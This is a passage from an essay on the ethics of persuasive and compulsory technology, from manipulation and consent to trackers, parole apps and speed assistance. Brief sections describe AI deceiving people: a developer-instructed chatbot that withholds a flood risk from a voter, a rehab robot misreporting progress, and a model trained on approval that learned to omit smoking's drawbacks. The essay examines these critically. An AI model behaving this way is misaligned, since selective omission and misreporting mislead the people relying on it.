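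The two accounts can give different verdicts on Janice's case, because her father's influence is open but may be indifferent to her reasons. Kiener describes a case of the opposite kind, where the influence is hidden but not indifferent to the patient's reasons. It is based on a real patient with early cervical cancer, whom Kiener calls Betty. She refused an operation that would almost certainly have cured her, because she felt well and because racial prejudice made her distrust her black doctor. Kiener then imagines that Betty regards white men from her religious community as nearly infallible. The medical team secretly takes advantage of this by sending a nurse who fits that description. He tells her only to take the evidence seriously and make up her own mind.

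The team hides its strategy and exploits a weakness, so Susser and colleagues would have to call this manipulation. But the team chose the nurse precisely because he could get Betty to look at her reasons for having the operation, so on Klenk's account it probably isn't. The two accounts seem to classify some familiar cases as follows:

| Case | Manipulation as hidden influence | Manipulation as indifference to reasons |
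| --- | --- | --- |
| A father openly makes his daughter feel guilty about a trip | No, though he may have attempted it | Yes, if he doesn't care whether she learns of any real danger |
| A medical team sends a trusted nurse to make a patient look at the evidence | Yes | Probably not |
| A cafeteria puts salad at eye level | Plausibly | Yes, if the owner does it only because it works |
| A food company prints calories on the packet | No | No, if the purpose is to inform |

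Kiener thinks Betty's consent may well be invalid if she believes the nurse is telling her to consent and simply obeys. But if she studies the evidence, sees that she has missed something important and decides for herself, he holds that she consents voluntarily, even though the nudge was hidden, was hard for her to resist and relied on her prejudice. He proposes that a nudge undermines voluntary consent only when nobody could justify it to the patient. Betty might be furious, but the team could probably tell her afterwards why they sent that nurse.

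Klenk's account is better for judging designers, but it tells us little about whether users respond voluntarily. Suppose Ruth's app recommends a documentary only because people like her tend to keep watching it. She reads the description, sees that the film is about a composer she loves, and watches it. The app's choice did not depend on whether she had good reasons to watch, but she had them and acted on them. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock similarly argue that a person can be manipulated while fully autonomous. They conclude that only empirical research can establish whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

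The indifference account may also be too broad. It could count a baker as manipulative for painting her shop front yellow to attract customers, since she does not care whether the colour gives them a reason to buy bread. Klenk says it remains a challenge to avoid calling too many generative AI systems manipulative.

The account of hidden influence is more useful for judging voluntariness because it concerns what the user can notice and consider. But Zaire's case shows that a person can notice an influence without being able to control it. Smids's description of manipulation covers both awareness and control, and control seems more important.

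### Jacobs on persuasion without argument

Many medical ethicists reserve the word "persuasion" for influence by reasons and count everything between that and coercion as manipulation. This puts a cheerful badge in the same category as a confidence trick. Jacobs proposes a broader notion of persuasion that includes framing, defaults, appeals to emotion or authority, and peer pressure. She sets these conditions:

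- The influence never significantly blocks or burdens the person's options.
- The person knows that someone is intentionally influencing her, and knows how.
- The influence is in her best interests and fits her own goals.

One of Jacobs's examples is the GlowCap, a pill-bottle cap that flashes orange when it is time to take a medicine. The light isn't an argument, but a patient who wants to take her pills understands how it is meant to influence her and can ignore it. The influence of Daniel's app would also be voluntary if he had chosen to have it show him a photograph of his daughter whenever he was likely to smoke, because he would know that the photograph plays on his emotions and would want it to.

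The requirement to know how the influence works is hard to meet if we take it literally. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender system ranks videos, and its engineers may not fully understand it either. A weaker version would require only that people know what kind of influence it is, for example that the app shows them whatever has kept similar people watching. That would be enough for Ruth to decide how far to trust the app's suggestions.

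The requirement about best interests raises a different problem. An honest poster for chocolate would hide nothing and block nothing, but the chocolate is bad for the customer's teeth, so the poster doesn't persuade in Jacobs's sense. It doesn't coerce either, and it doesn't manipulate, because Jacobs adopts the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. She therefore has no name for one of the most common kinds of influence, even though someone can buy chocolate voluntarily while knowing what it does to her teeth.

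It seems better to read Jacobs's list as conditions for acceptable persuasion, since she based it partly on criteria for morally permissible nudges. The first two conditions bear on whether people respond voluntarily. The third is about whether the influence is good for them and whether they share its aim.

The definitions also affect how strongly people condemn manipulation. Jacobs says manipulation is always impermissible. Klenk suspects it is often permissible, as when parents influence young children. A father who gets his toddler into her coat by making it a race doesn't care whether the race shows her any reason to keep warm, so by Klenk's definition he manipulates her. Few people would want to forbid that, and it would be odd to give it the same name as what Jacobs condemns.

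### Telling people about the influence

If hidden influence is the problem, the obvious remedy is to disclose it. The 1999 ethical rules for persuasive technology include a principle that designers should disclose their motivations, methods and intended outcomes, unless doing so would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The reasoning behind the exception is that people are harder to influence when they know someone is trying. They distrust a salesman who praises a used car but believe a stranger with nothing to gain from the sale. Full disclosure might therefore weaken useful persuasion as well as harmful persuasion.

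Some cases make the exception attractive. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, cites research on robots that help people recover from strokes. A patient may recover better if the robot obscures how much progress she has really made, and doing so would be pointless if the robot told her each time.

But her hospital could tell her before treatment begins that the robot will sometimes misreport her progress, and let her refuse. This is much better than saying nothing, but she still couldn't recognise the influence when it occurs, which is the weakness Smids finds in subliminal feedback. She would have voluntarily accepted the treatment, but it is harder to say that she would be voluntarily making the extra effort on a particular afternoon.

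The exception is a problem because designers apply it to themselves. Nora believes that her goal is ethical and that telling Tom about it would put him off, so she could excuse herself from telling him. Nobody else could check her judgment because nobody else would know about it. The exception also applies mainly to methods that depend on people's ignorance, which Susser and colleagues call manipulative. A good enough goal might justify such a method, but it can't make the user's response voluntary.

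The thermostat experiment is some evidence that an influence can still work when people know about it. The participants knew what the coloured light was for, and it still worked better than numbers. But we can't tell how much, if at all, disclosure weakened the effect, because the experiment mainly compared light with numbers, not informed people with uninformed ones. The participants had also been asked to save energy, so they had no motive to resist. Someone who learns that a machine is working against her goals may respond very differently.

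What designers disclose also matters. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish secrecy about the intent to influence from secrecy about the means. A woman may know that a social media company wants her to spend more time on its site, but not that it tries to keep her there by recommending videos increasingly sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. She would learn neither the purpose of a message nor its method from a label saying that AI wrote it.

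Some pressure remains even when an influence is fully disclosed, as another of Kiener's cases illustrates. Alan is known for saying that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he hates medical procedures and has never volunteered. Carl, a researcher with a grudge, surprises him on live television by asking him to join a trial. Alan knows Carl well and sees at once what he is doing, but agrees because the audience is watching. Kiener uses the case to argue that an influence can be transparent and meet the usual conditions for an acceptable nudge, yet still undermine voluntary consent.

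A machine can do something similar. An exercise app might ask a user, in front of all her colleagues, whether she will join this month's running challenge. Nothing is hidden and there is a "no" button, but she may be embarrassed to press it. To make her answer more voluntary, the designer would have to let her answer privately and take her time, which would help much more than explaining the psychology of embarrassment to her.

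### When the influence consists of information

Nelson and colleagues treat persuasion by reasons as the model of influence that doesn't control people. But even a chatbot that gives people facts and arguments can steer them in ways they don't notice. Kiener points out that patients are much less likely to accept an operation described as having a 10% chance of failure than the same operation described as having a 90% chance of success.

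Choosing which facts to mention gives a speaker even more power. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a plan to build houses near her village, and the housing developer has instructed the chatbot to win people over. In five minutes it gives her twenty accurate figures about rents, jobs and school places, but it leaves out the flood risk. She can't check all twenty figures during the conversation, and she won't know to look into the flood risk unless she already suspects there is one. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list withholding information and overwhelming people with irrelevant information among the ways to bypass someone's reason.

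Leaving out the flood risk seems deceptive in Smids's sense, but every message leaves something out, so we need a standard for what it must include. A reasonable one is that the chatbot should include anything its provider knows would probably change the voter's mind. This standard is harder to apply when nobody chose the omission. For example, the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking without anyone telling it to.

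Truthful arguments can also come from someone who doesn't care about the truth. Klenk discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. On Klenk's account she acts manipulatively, since she would have used slogans if slogans had worked better. But a voter who checks the politician's arguments and finds them sound can accept them voluntarily. The voter still loses a reason to trust the unchecked arguments, which may be most of them when the persuader is a chatbot.

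Smids's condition of intentional action is also hard to apply to changes of attitude. The voter can decide to ask a question or end the conversation, but she can't simply decide to believe that rents will fall. So when a machine changes what people think, whether the change is voluntary depends almost entirely on whether they were free from controlling influences. They need to be able to find out who is behind the argument and what the other side would say. The voter could ask the chatbot for the best case against the houses. If the developer's instructions prevent it from giving her one, it has been arguing for one side while she believed it was advising her.

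### Legal protection

The law already restricts some of these methods, such as subliminal advertising, which Smids mentions is prohibited. Faraoni thinks that existing rights don't go far enough. Rights to hold and express a thought protect people who have already formed one, but a machine can interfere while they are still making up their minds. Faraoni therefore proposes a right to mental self-determination, to protect people's control over how they reach their decisions.

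The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is narrower. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. None of the philosophical accounts of manipulation requires harm. If a heating control secretly flashed messages at its owner and the only effect was to save her money, it would still violate the right Faraoni proposes, but it might well be legal under the Act.

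## When people are not free to refuse the machine

The owner of the secretly flashing heating control had bought it herself, and could take it off the wall if she found out about the flashing. Other people have a persuasive machine because an employer, a court or a parliament decided that they should. Suppose an employer requires an office worker to wear a step counter. Every evening it shows her an accurate figure and suggests a walk, and she usually stays on the sofa. Her response is voluntary by the two conditions Smids proposes, since she acts intentionally and nothing controls what she does, even though she isn't free to take the counter off.

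People can refuse a machine when someone first offers it, stop using it later, or keep it and switch off one function, but only if they know it is there. Melanie Peters, director of the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies the social effects of technology, gives an example in the foreword to *Sincere support* (Kool, Timmer and van Est, 2015), a book about digital coaches. Peters's new smartphone came with an activity tracker installed. Peters noticed the tracker only after a few weeks, and then asked the shop for help switching it off.

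### Agreement on the goal and freedom to refuse

The editors of that book also wrote a short paper on persuasion at work and in other group settings. Timmer, Kool and van Est (2015), in *Ethical Challenges in Emerging Applications of Persuasive Technology*, ask whether the user agrees with the provider about the goal, and whether the user can choose not to use the technology. With a case added to each cell, their table looks like this:

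| Timmer and colleagues | Agreement on the goal | No agreement on the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary use | Daniel installs an app to help him quit smoking | Tom knows that Nora wants him to give up meat, but keeps her planner because he is bad at planning meals |
| Mandatory use | A truck driver who likes saving fuel has to use his company's fuel-saving system | An office worker who wants her employer to leave her health alone has to wear its step counter |

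Timmer and colleagues argue that persuasion becomes ethically problematic towards the bottom right. The truck driver has lost a choice, but the system presses him to do something he wants to do anyway. Tom's planner works against some of his wishes, but he can delete it. The office worker is pressed towards a goal she doesn't accept and can't get away from the pressure. Timmer and colleagues say this shifts persuasion towards coercion.

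If nobody else sees the employee's figures and nothing happens when she ignores them, her employer has forced her to wear a device but not to walk. That changes once her manager can see the figures and she has reason to fear his response. Workplace systems commonly report to managers, so the worry about coercion is fair, but it depends on who sees the data as well as who chose the goal.

Timmer and colleagues ask whether the benefits of compulsory use can justify the loss of autonomy, and don't conclude that it is always wrong. They want scrutiny whenever an employer, insurer or government imposes a persuasive system. They also cite a Dutch advisory council, which told its government in 2014 to be cautious about persuading whole groups of people, be open about the methods, and discuss the goals publicly.

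### BP's fitness trackers

The line between voluntary and mandatory use is hard to draw when refusing costs money. Timmer and colleagues describe how the oil company BP offered its staff Fitbit activity trackers as part of a wellness programme. Employees could join a "Million Step Challenge" and earn points towards lower health insurance costs.

Nobody had to join, but employees may have worried about how it would look if they didn't, especially if their whole team was taking part. An employer also has power over its staff that a friend recommending a Fitbit does not. Timmer and colleagues also cite the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who doubts that such programmes are voluntary for people on tight budgets, because they can't do without the health benefits. A cleaner with two children may join because of points that an engineer on a large salary could ignore.

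People are usually free to turn down rewards, but describing BP's offer as a reward does not show that its employees were free to refuse. The difference between a reward and a penalty can be a matter of presentation. Suppose a company charges every employee 100 dollars a month for health cover and takes off 50 for those who wear a tracker. It could instead charge 50 and add 50 for those who refuse. Everyone would pay the same, though the second scheme looks much more like a threat. A more informative comparison is with what employees would have paid if the company had never introduced trackers. If they would have paid 50, the "discount" is a charge for refusing.

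The reward also makes joining weaker evidence that an employee shares the goal of getting fitter. Someone who signs up may just want the money, and BP would see the same step count either way. To find out whether its staff share the goal, a company could offer the same discount for other activities too, such as attending a first-aid course, and see how many still choose the tracker. This would also be fairer to people who can't walk far.

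Stopping can also cause problems for the user. Jacobs makes this point in reply to the objection that persuasive technology needs no elaborate consent procedure because people can just stop using it. Her example is someone recovering from a severe burnout who uses such a system to return to work. Stopping could complicate her return, so she may keep using the system after she no longer agrees with it. Jacobs also mentions employees who might have to repay their employer for a system they abandon. People in either situation would have had little reason to think about these consequences when they agreed to use the system.

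### Fleetboard and changes of purpose

Consent can also lose its value when the provider changes what it does with the machine. Daimler's Fleetboard uses satellite positioning in trucks to let fleet managers analyse fuel consumption and driving style. Drivers receive feedback meant to persuade them to use less fuel. But Timmer and colleagues point out that managers can also use the information to check on a driver's breaks and downtime. They call this function creep, which happens when someone introduces a system for one purpose and then uses it for another.

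Suppose a driver agrees to the system in January because he cares about his carbon footprint and wants to know when he brakes too hard. In June his manager opens the same records and asks why the truck stood outside a café for 50 minutes. The driver still gets the same tips about braking. But if he can't now have the system removed, he has moved from the top left cell of the table to the bottom right without making a second decision.

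The manager may have wanted to save money all along. This doesn't have to matter while the same driving lowers both fuel bills and emissions, but it does matter once the company can save more by shortening breaks.

Timmer and colleagues recommend open discussion and agreement about the goals, methods and interests involved. They also mention a proposal for an "information leaflet", like the one that comes with medicine, to tell users what a persuasive system is for and how it works. A leaflet would help the driver in January, but it can only list the purposes the company has at the time. The company could ask him again in June, but he might find it hard to say no to the person who assigns his routes. Limiting the data from the start would be safer. The truck could give the driver detailed feedback but send the office only a monthly fuel total, so the manager would have no detailed records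 to repurpose.

Newer designs make this harder, because they give the manager a part in the coaching. For their master's thesis with the truck maker Volvo, *There's no one in the whole haulage industry who says, damn*, Forslund and Witte (2026) designed an eco-driving coach based on a large language model. The driver starts the conversation and talks to the coach by voice. After the trip he can note anything that made efficient driving difficult. A separate screen shows the fleet manager an overview of driving sessions and flags those where a talk with the driver might be useful.

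There is a good case for involving the manager, because a score alone doesn't show that a driver had a heavy load or a steep road. Forslund and Witte wanted managers to see that context and to recognise good driving. They found that conditions in the organisation shape how drivers experience the support, and they cite research suggesting that continuous monitoring of trucks can change power relations and reduce the sense of freedom that drivers associate with the job. A driver who trusts his manager might welcome the talk, but another might worry that the coach will be used to gather evidence against him.

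The coach was a prototype, and the researchers used a method in which a person does part of the machine's work, secretly or openly. They studied how to design such a coach, so the study isn't evidence that employers force drivers to use one. But it shows that a company would have to add little to turn coaching into supervision. Conversation could also reveal more than a position record. If the employer can read the conversation, a driver who tells the coach that he braked late because he slept badly has given his employer a reason to worry about him.

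*Exploring the challenges faced by Dutch truck drivers* reports a survey of 3,708 respondents, whose written comments on such technology praised improvements in safety and fuel efficiency but raised concerns about reliability and intrusiveness. That fits the Fleetboard case, where a driver can value the braking advice but object to what else the system reports.

### Miriam and her pill bottle

People can find it hard to refuse even when nobody has authority over them. Jacobs imagines Miriam, who is 88, lives alone and has trouble remembering to take her medicines for cholesterol, high blood pressure and osteoporosis. The flashing GlowCap on her pill bottle helps her keep living at home. It also produces an online report of how well she keeps to her schedule, and the company can share this report with her family and carers if she asks.

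Miriam depends on these people, so she may be reluctant to refuse them access. Once they have it, they might conclude from a few missed doses that she should move to a nursing home, even against her wishes. A device meant to make her more independent could leave her feeling more powerless. Jacobs calls this a pathogenic vulnerability, one that arises or gets worse because of an attempt to help.

Miriam seems to belong in the best cell of the table, since she wants to take her pills and nobody makes her use the cap. But the table treats using the machine as a single choice, and she wants the cap's light without its report.

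Jacobs's general remedy is to make consent easy to withdraw. That works less well for Miriam, because if the reports stopped, her daughter would probably ring to ask why, and Miriam would have to explain herself to someone whose help she needs. The maker could spare her some of this by selling a cap that only flashes, or by leaving the reports off unless she turns them on. A doctor or pharmacist could also ask her about sharing when her family isn't in the room.

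Her daughter's wish for the report isn't unreasonable, since missed blood pressure tablets can be dangerous. But the daughter could get most of the protection from a message sent only after, say, three missed days. She doesn't need to know when her mother takes a pill two hours late.

### Offenders and the right to mental liberty

A prisoner's position is more extreme than Miriam's, because the people who offer him the machine can keep him locked up. Ligthart and colleagues studied criminal justice because they think pressure to use persuasive technology is most likely there, and most likely to be lawful. One existing system, an ankle bracelet, measures alcohol in the wearer's sweat every thirty minutes and makes the results available to his parole or probation officer. Another phones people on parole every day with questions about their situation and gives them feedback on their answers.

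Their most difficult case is a possible use of virtual reality on a man the authorities consider too dangerous to release. A new application can place him in simulated situations, monitor his reactions, and try to influence them to reduce the risk. He can resist its effects, but the authorities won't consider releasing him until he has used it.

Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on what would have happened otherwise, as it did with the insurance discount. If the man would lawfully have stayed in prison anyway, the application gives him a chance he didn't have. If he was already due for release and the authorities added the condition afterwards, they are threatening him with extra time. Even in the first case, we can infer little from his agreement about whether he wants to change, because he has an excellent reason to agree to almost anything.

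If his consent is doubtful, we have to ask whether the state may try to change his mind without it. Ligthart and colleagues discuss this as a question about a right to mental liberty. Roughly, this is a right against certain ways in which someone may intentionally alter a person's mental states without consent. No European treaty contains it under that name, but the European Convention on Human Rights protects parts of it:

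- Article 9 protects freedom of thought. Its inner part, which covers what a person thinks and believes, is absolute, so nothing can justify an infringement.
- Article 8 protects private life, which the European Court of Human Rights takes to include psychological integrity. A state may infringe this right if it has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim and the infringement is necessary.

The man's position depends heavily on which article applies. If Article 9 protected every thought, the absolute ban might cover ordinary advertising. Some lawyers therefore read the article narrowly, as protecting only serious convictions. The court has not settled the question. On the narrow reading, an attempt to change how an offender thinks about alcohol might fall outside Article 9, and the state would then have to justify it only under Article 8.

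Ligthart and colleagues suggest considering how significant the mental change is, what the people behind it intend, and what means they use. They think the means raise the most important questions. They doubt that asking whether an influence engages a person's reason, or whether he can resist it, gives clear answers, though either may make the influence seem less troubling. For example, a virtual courtroom designed to frighten a man gives him something to think about, but it also influences him through fear.

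They then compare two conditions of parole for a man convicted of sexual assault. One requires him to attend a treatment programme, and the other requires him to use an app that aims at the same changes in his thinking and achieves them equally well. Courts already impose such programmes, and people don't usually think they violate freedom of thought. So anyone who objects to the app has to identify a relevant difference or object to the programme as well.

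One possible difference is that the app can reach him in his bedroom at any hour and never gets tired or embarrassed, whereas the course ends and the tutor goes home. But he may find a phone easier to ignore than a tutor sitting opposite him. Ligthart and colleagues leave the question open. The difference in persistence seems important, but a court could make the app much more like the course by requiring it to work only at agreed times. If the authorities insisted on access at all hours, they would need to explain why the course doesn't need it.

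### Intelligent speed assistance

The usual argument for treating offenders without their full consent is that it protects other people. A similar argument supports compulsory intelligent speed assistance for drivers who have committed no crime. The device uses cameras, satellite positioning or both to find the speed limit and help the driver keep to it. According to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, it became compulsory for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars sold from July 2024.

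The legislators chose the target behaviour, but carmakers choose between four methods. Two start with a visual signal and, if the driver doesn't respond, add either a sound or a vibration. The third pushes back through the accelerator, and the fourth slows the car automatically. The driver can override the last two by pressing the pedal harder. The warnings must be as short as possible to avoid annoying people, which partly answers Smids's complaint about endless seat-belt alarms. So the buyer of a new car can't choose whether it has the system, but she still decides how fast to drive.

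In a 2018 article, Smids argues that the law should require both speed warnings and speed limiters in all cars. He had earlier classed a limiter that drivers cannot override as coercion, so by his own account he is defending something other than persuasion. He points out that drivers often speed, and that the law already forbids this because it puts other road users at unacceptable risk. He holds that the harm that justifies punishing speeding also justifies equipping cars to prevent it.

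He considers three objections. A speed limiter may create new risks for drivers, but he thinks they should accept these to reduce the danger to everyone else. The limiter also takes away some opportunities to show self-restraint, which he considers a defensible loss. And someone who accepts a limiter can still reject other technologies that regulate behaviour.

*Need for speed?* reaches a similar conclusion about limiters from a more general principle. It holds that the state should regulate how companies design a product when all of the following are true:

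- regulation would greatly reduce the harm that people do to others by using the product illegally, without causing comparable harm;
- that use ought to be illegal;
- people could still use the product in every significant lawful way;
- no other feasible method would work better.

The paper applies this to cars. It cites trials suggesting that speed limiters in all vehicles would cut fatal accidents by 25% to 50%, and studies that found limiters three to ten times more effective at reducing accidents than systems that only advise the driver. About one in four traffic victims is a cyclist or pedestrian. Some of them can't afford a car, so they bear the risks of speeding but don't get the shorter travel times.

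The legal scholar Roger Brownsword worries that people stop being active moral agents when technology removes the option of doing wrong. The paper argues that a driver with a speed limiter can still tailgate, overtake badly or fail to pay attention, so she has plenty of opportunities left to behave well. That seems right, and the driver's moral development also seems a poor reason to risk a pedestrian's life.

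The move from punishing speeding to preventing it is harder to justify. A driver who speeds to hospital with a bleeding passenger breaks the law, but she can explain herself afterwards. A speed limiter would slow her down whatever her reason. Defenders of limiters can plausibly say that such journeys are rare compared with deaths from speeding. They could also allow an emergency override that the driver has to account for later.

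A more practical problem is that the machine may get the speed limit wrong. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. The worst system was 91.3% accurate when measured over distance, as the EU rules require, which was just enough for approval. It was right at only 74.3% of speed limit changes. The distance figure is higher because a long stretch of motorway with a single limit adds many kilometres that are easy to get right.

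Doyle (2026) reports in *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* that even the best car tested was wrong at about one speed-limit change in ten. Some cars displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 and 100 miles per hour. A driver can ignore a false warning, but if her car slowed to 5 on a fast road and she couldn't override it, she and the people behind her would be in danger. She would also have lost a lawful use of her car. The principle in *Need for speed?* therefore supports limiters only if they are reliable enough, and these tests are a good reason to keep the override for now.

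### Drivers who switch it off

A drawback of the override is that drivers who don't want the system can defeat it. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) covers more than 500 truck drivers. About 16% turned off speed assistance, compared with 56% who turned off lane-keeping assistance. More than half found frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, and 32% had received no instruction in how to use the systems.

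Drivers switch speed assistance off for different reasons, which deserve different responses. If a car keeps misreading signs, the driver has a good complaint and the maker should fix the fault. But in a survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, most people who had disabled the function said they felt they didn't need it. That would be a strong reason if the device protected only the driver, but it is much weaker because the device also protects other people, such as children on a crossing.

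Surveys of acceptance need similarly careful reading. In *ISA in the USA?*, a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, over 60% of drivers found a warning system acceptable or said they would leave it on, compared with about half for an accelerator pedal that resists or a speed limiter. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, very little of the preference for warnings remained, though drivers were 21% more likely to say they would keep the pedal on than the limiter.

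Drivers' answers depended heavily on when the system would step in. Between a quarter and a third accepted a system that would intervene at one or two miles per hour above the speed limit, while majorities accepted one that would intervene at ten. Some of those who accepted the higher threshold may have been accepting a system that would rarely affect them.

Acceptance may also grow with use. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* found that, according to most fleet managers, drivers were at first wary of losing control and privacy but came to accept the system. Some saw that it reduced their risk of a ticket or could protect them in a disciplinary case. This is encouraging, but it is the managers' account, and a driver who still dislikes the system after a year may have stopped telling them so.

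Edinburgh Napier University's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) reports that half of the stakeholders who favoured intervening systems thought advisory ones could come first, to build public trust. This may be good politics, but people who accepted a warning have not agreed to a limiter. If a government later used the same cameras and maps to introduce limiters, it ought to argue for them openly. Otherwise it would be doing to drivers what the fleet manager did with the fuel data.

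Another possibility is to compel only the most dangerous drivers. Through its *Stop Excessive Speeders* campaign, the British motoring organisation RAC supports a trial of intervening speed assistance for serious and repeat offenders, whom fines and penalty points have failed to stop. This avoids restricting careful drivers, and the offenders' own conduct gives a reason to restrict them. It also interferes less with a person's mind than the virtual-reality treatment, because a driver whose speed is limited can still think that speed limits are stupid. But it would do nothing about dangerous drivers whom the police haven't yet caught.

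### Compulsion for the user's good or the provider's profit

The argument for speed assistance doesn't transfer easily to the office worker's step counter. A pedestrian never agreed to the risk that a speeding driver imposes on him, and he can do little to avoid it. If the office worker spends her evenings on the sofa, she bears most of the harm herself. Her employer would need a paternalistic argument for making her wear the counter.

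Inactive people may raise everybody's premiums, as an insurer could answer, but almost any habit costs other people something, including skiing and having children. If a small shared cost were enough to justify compulsory persuasion, very little of private life would be exempt. Speeding does much graver harm to identifiable people, who may die.

Compelling people for profit is harder to defend, because a company that wants people to do something for its benefit can usually pay them to agree. Work is a partial exception. The haulage company owns the truck and buys the diesel, so it may reasonably tell a driver to drive economically, just as it tells him where to deliver, and he took the job knowing he would be given instructions. But he did not agree to let his employer manage his sleep or step count at home, and having a fuel-saving system does not entitle the company to do so.

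Who decides also matters, as with Nora's planner. Voters can press for changes to the European vehicle rules, but an employee usually can't vote out the manager who introduced a tracker. If staff have a union or works council, it could negotiate what the tracker records and who may see it, which would give staff some of the influence that citizens have over the law.

Even a compulsory system with a good aim should collect no more than that aim requires. Since July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), new cars and vans in the EU must also have a system that warns distracted drivers. The warnings protect other people as well as the driver, but the system has to observe her to detect distraction, and her insurer or employer might want that data. It can warn her without keeping a record of each time she looks away.
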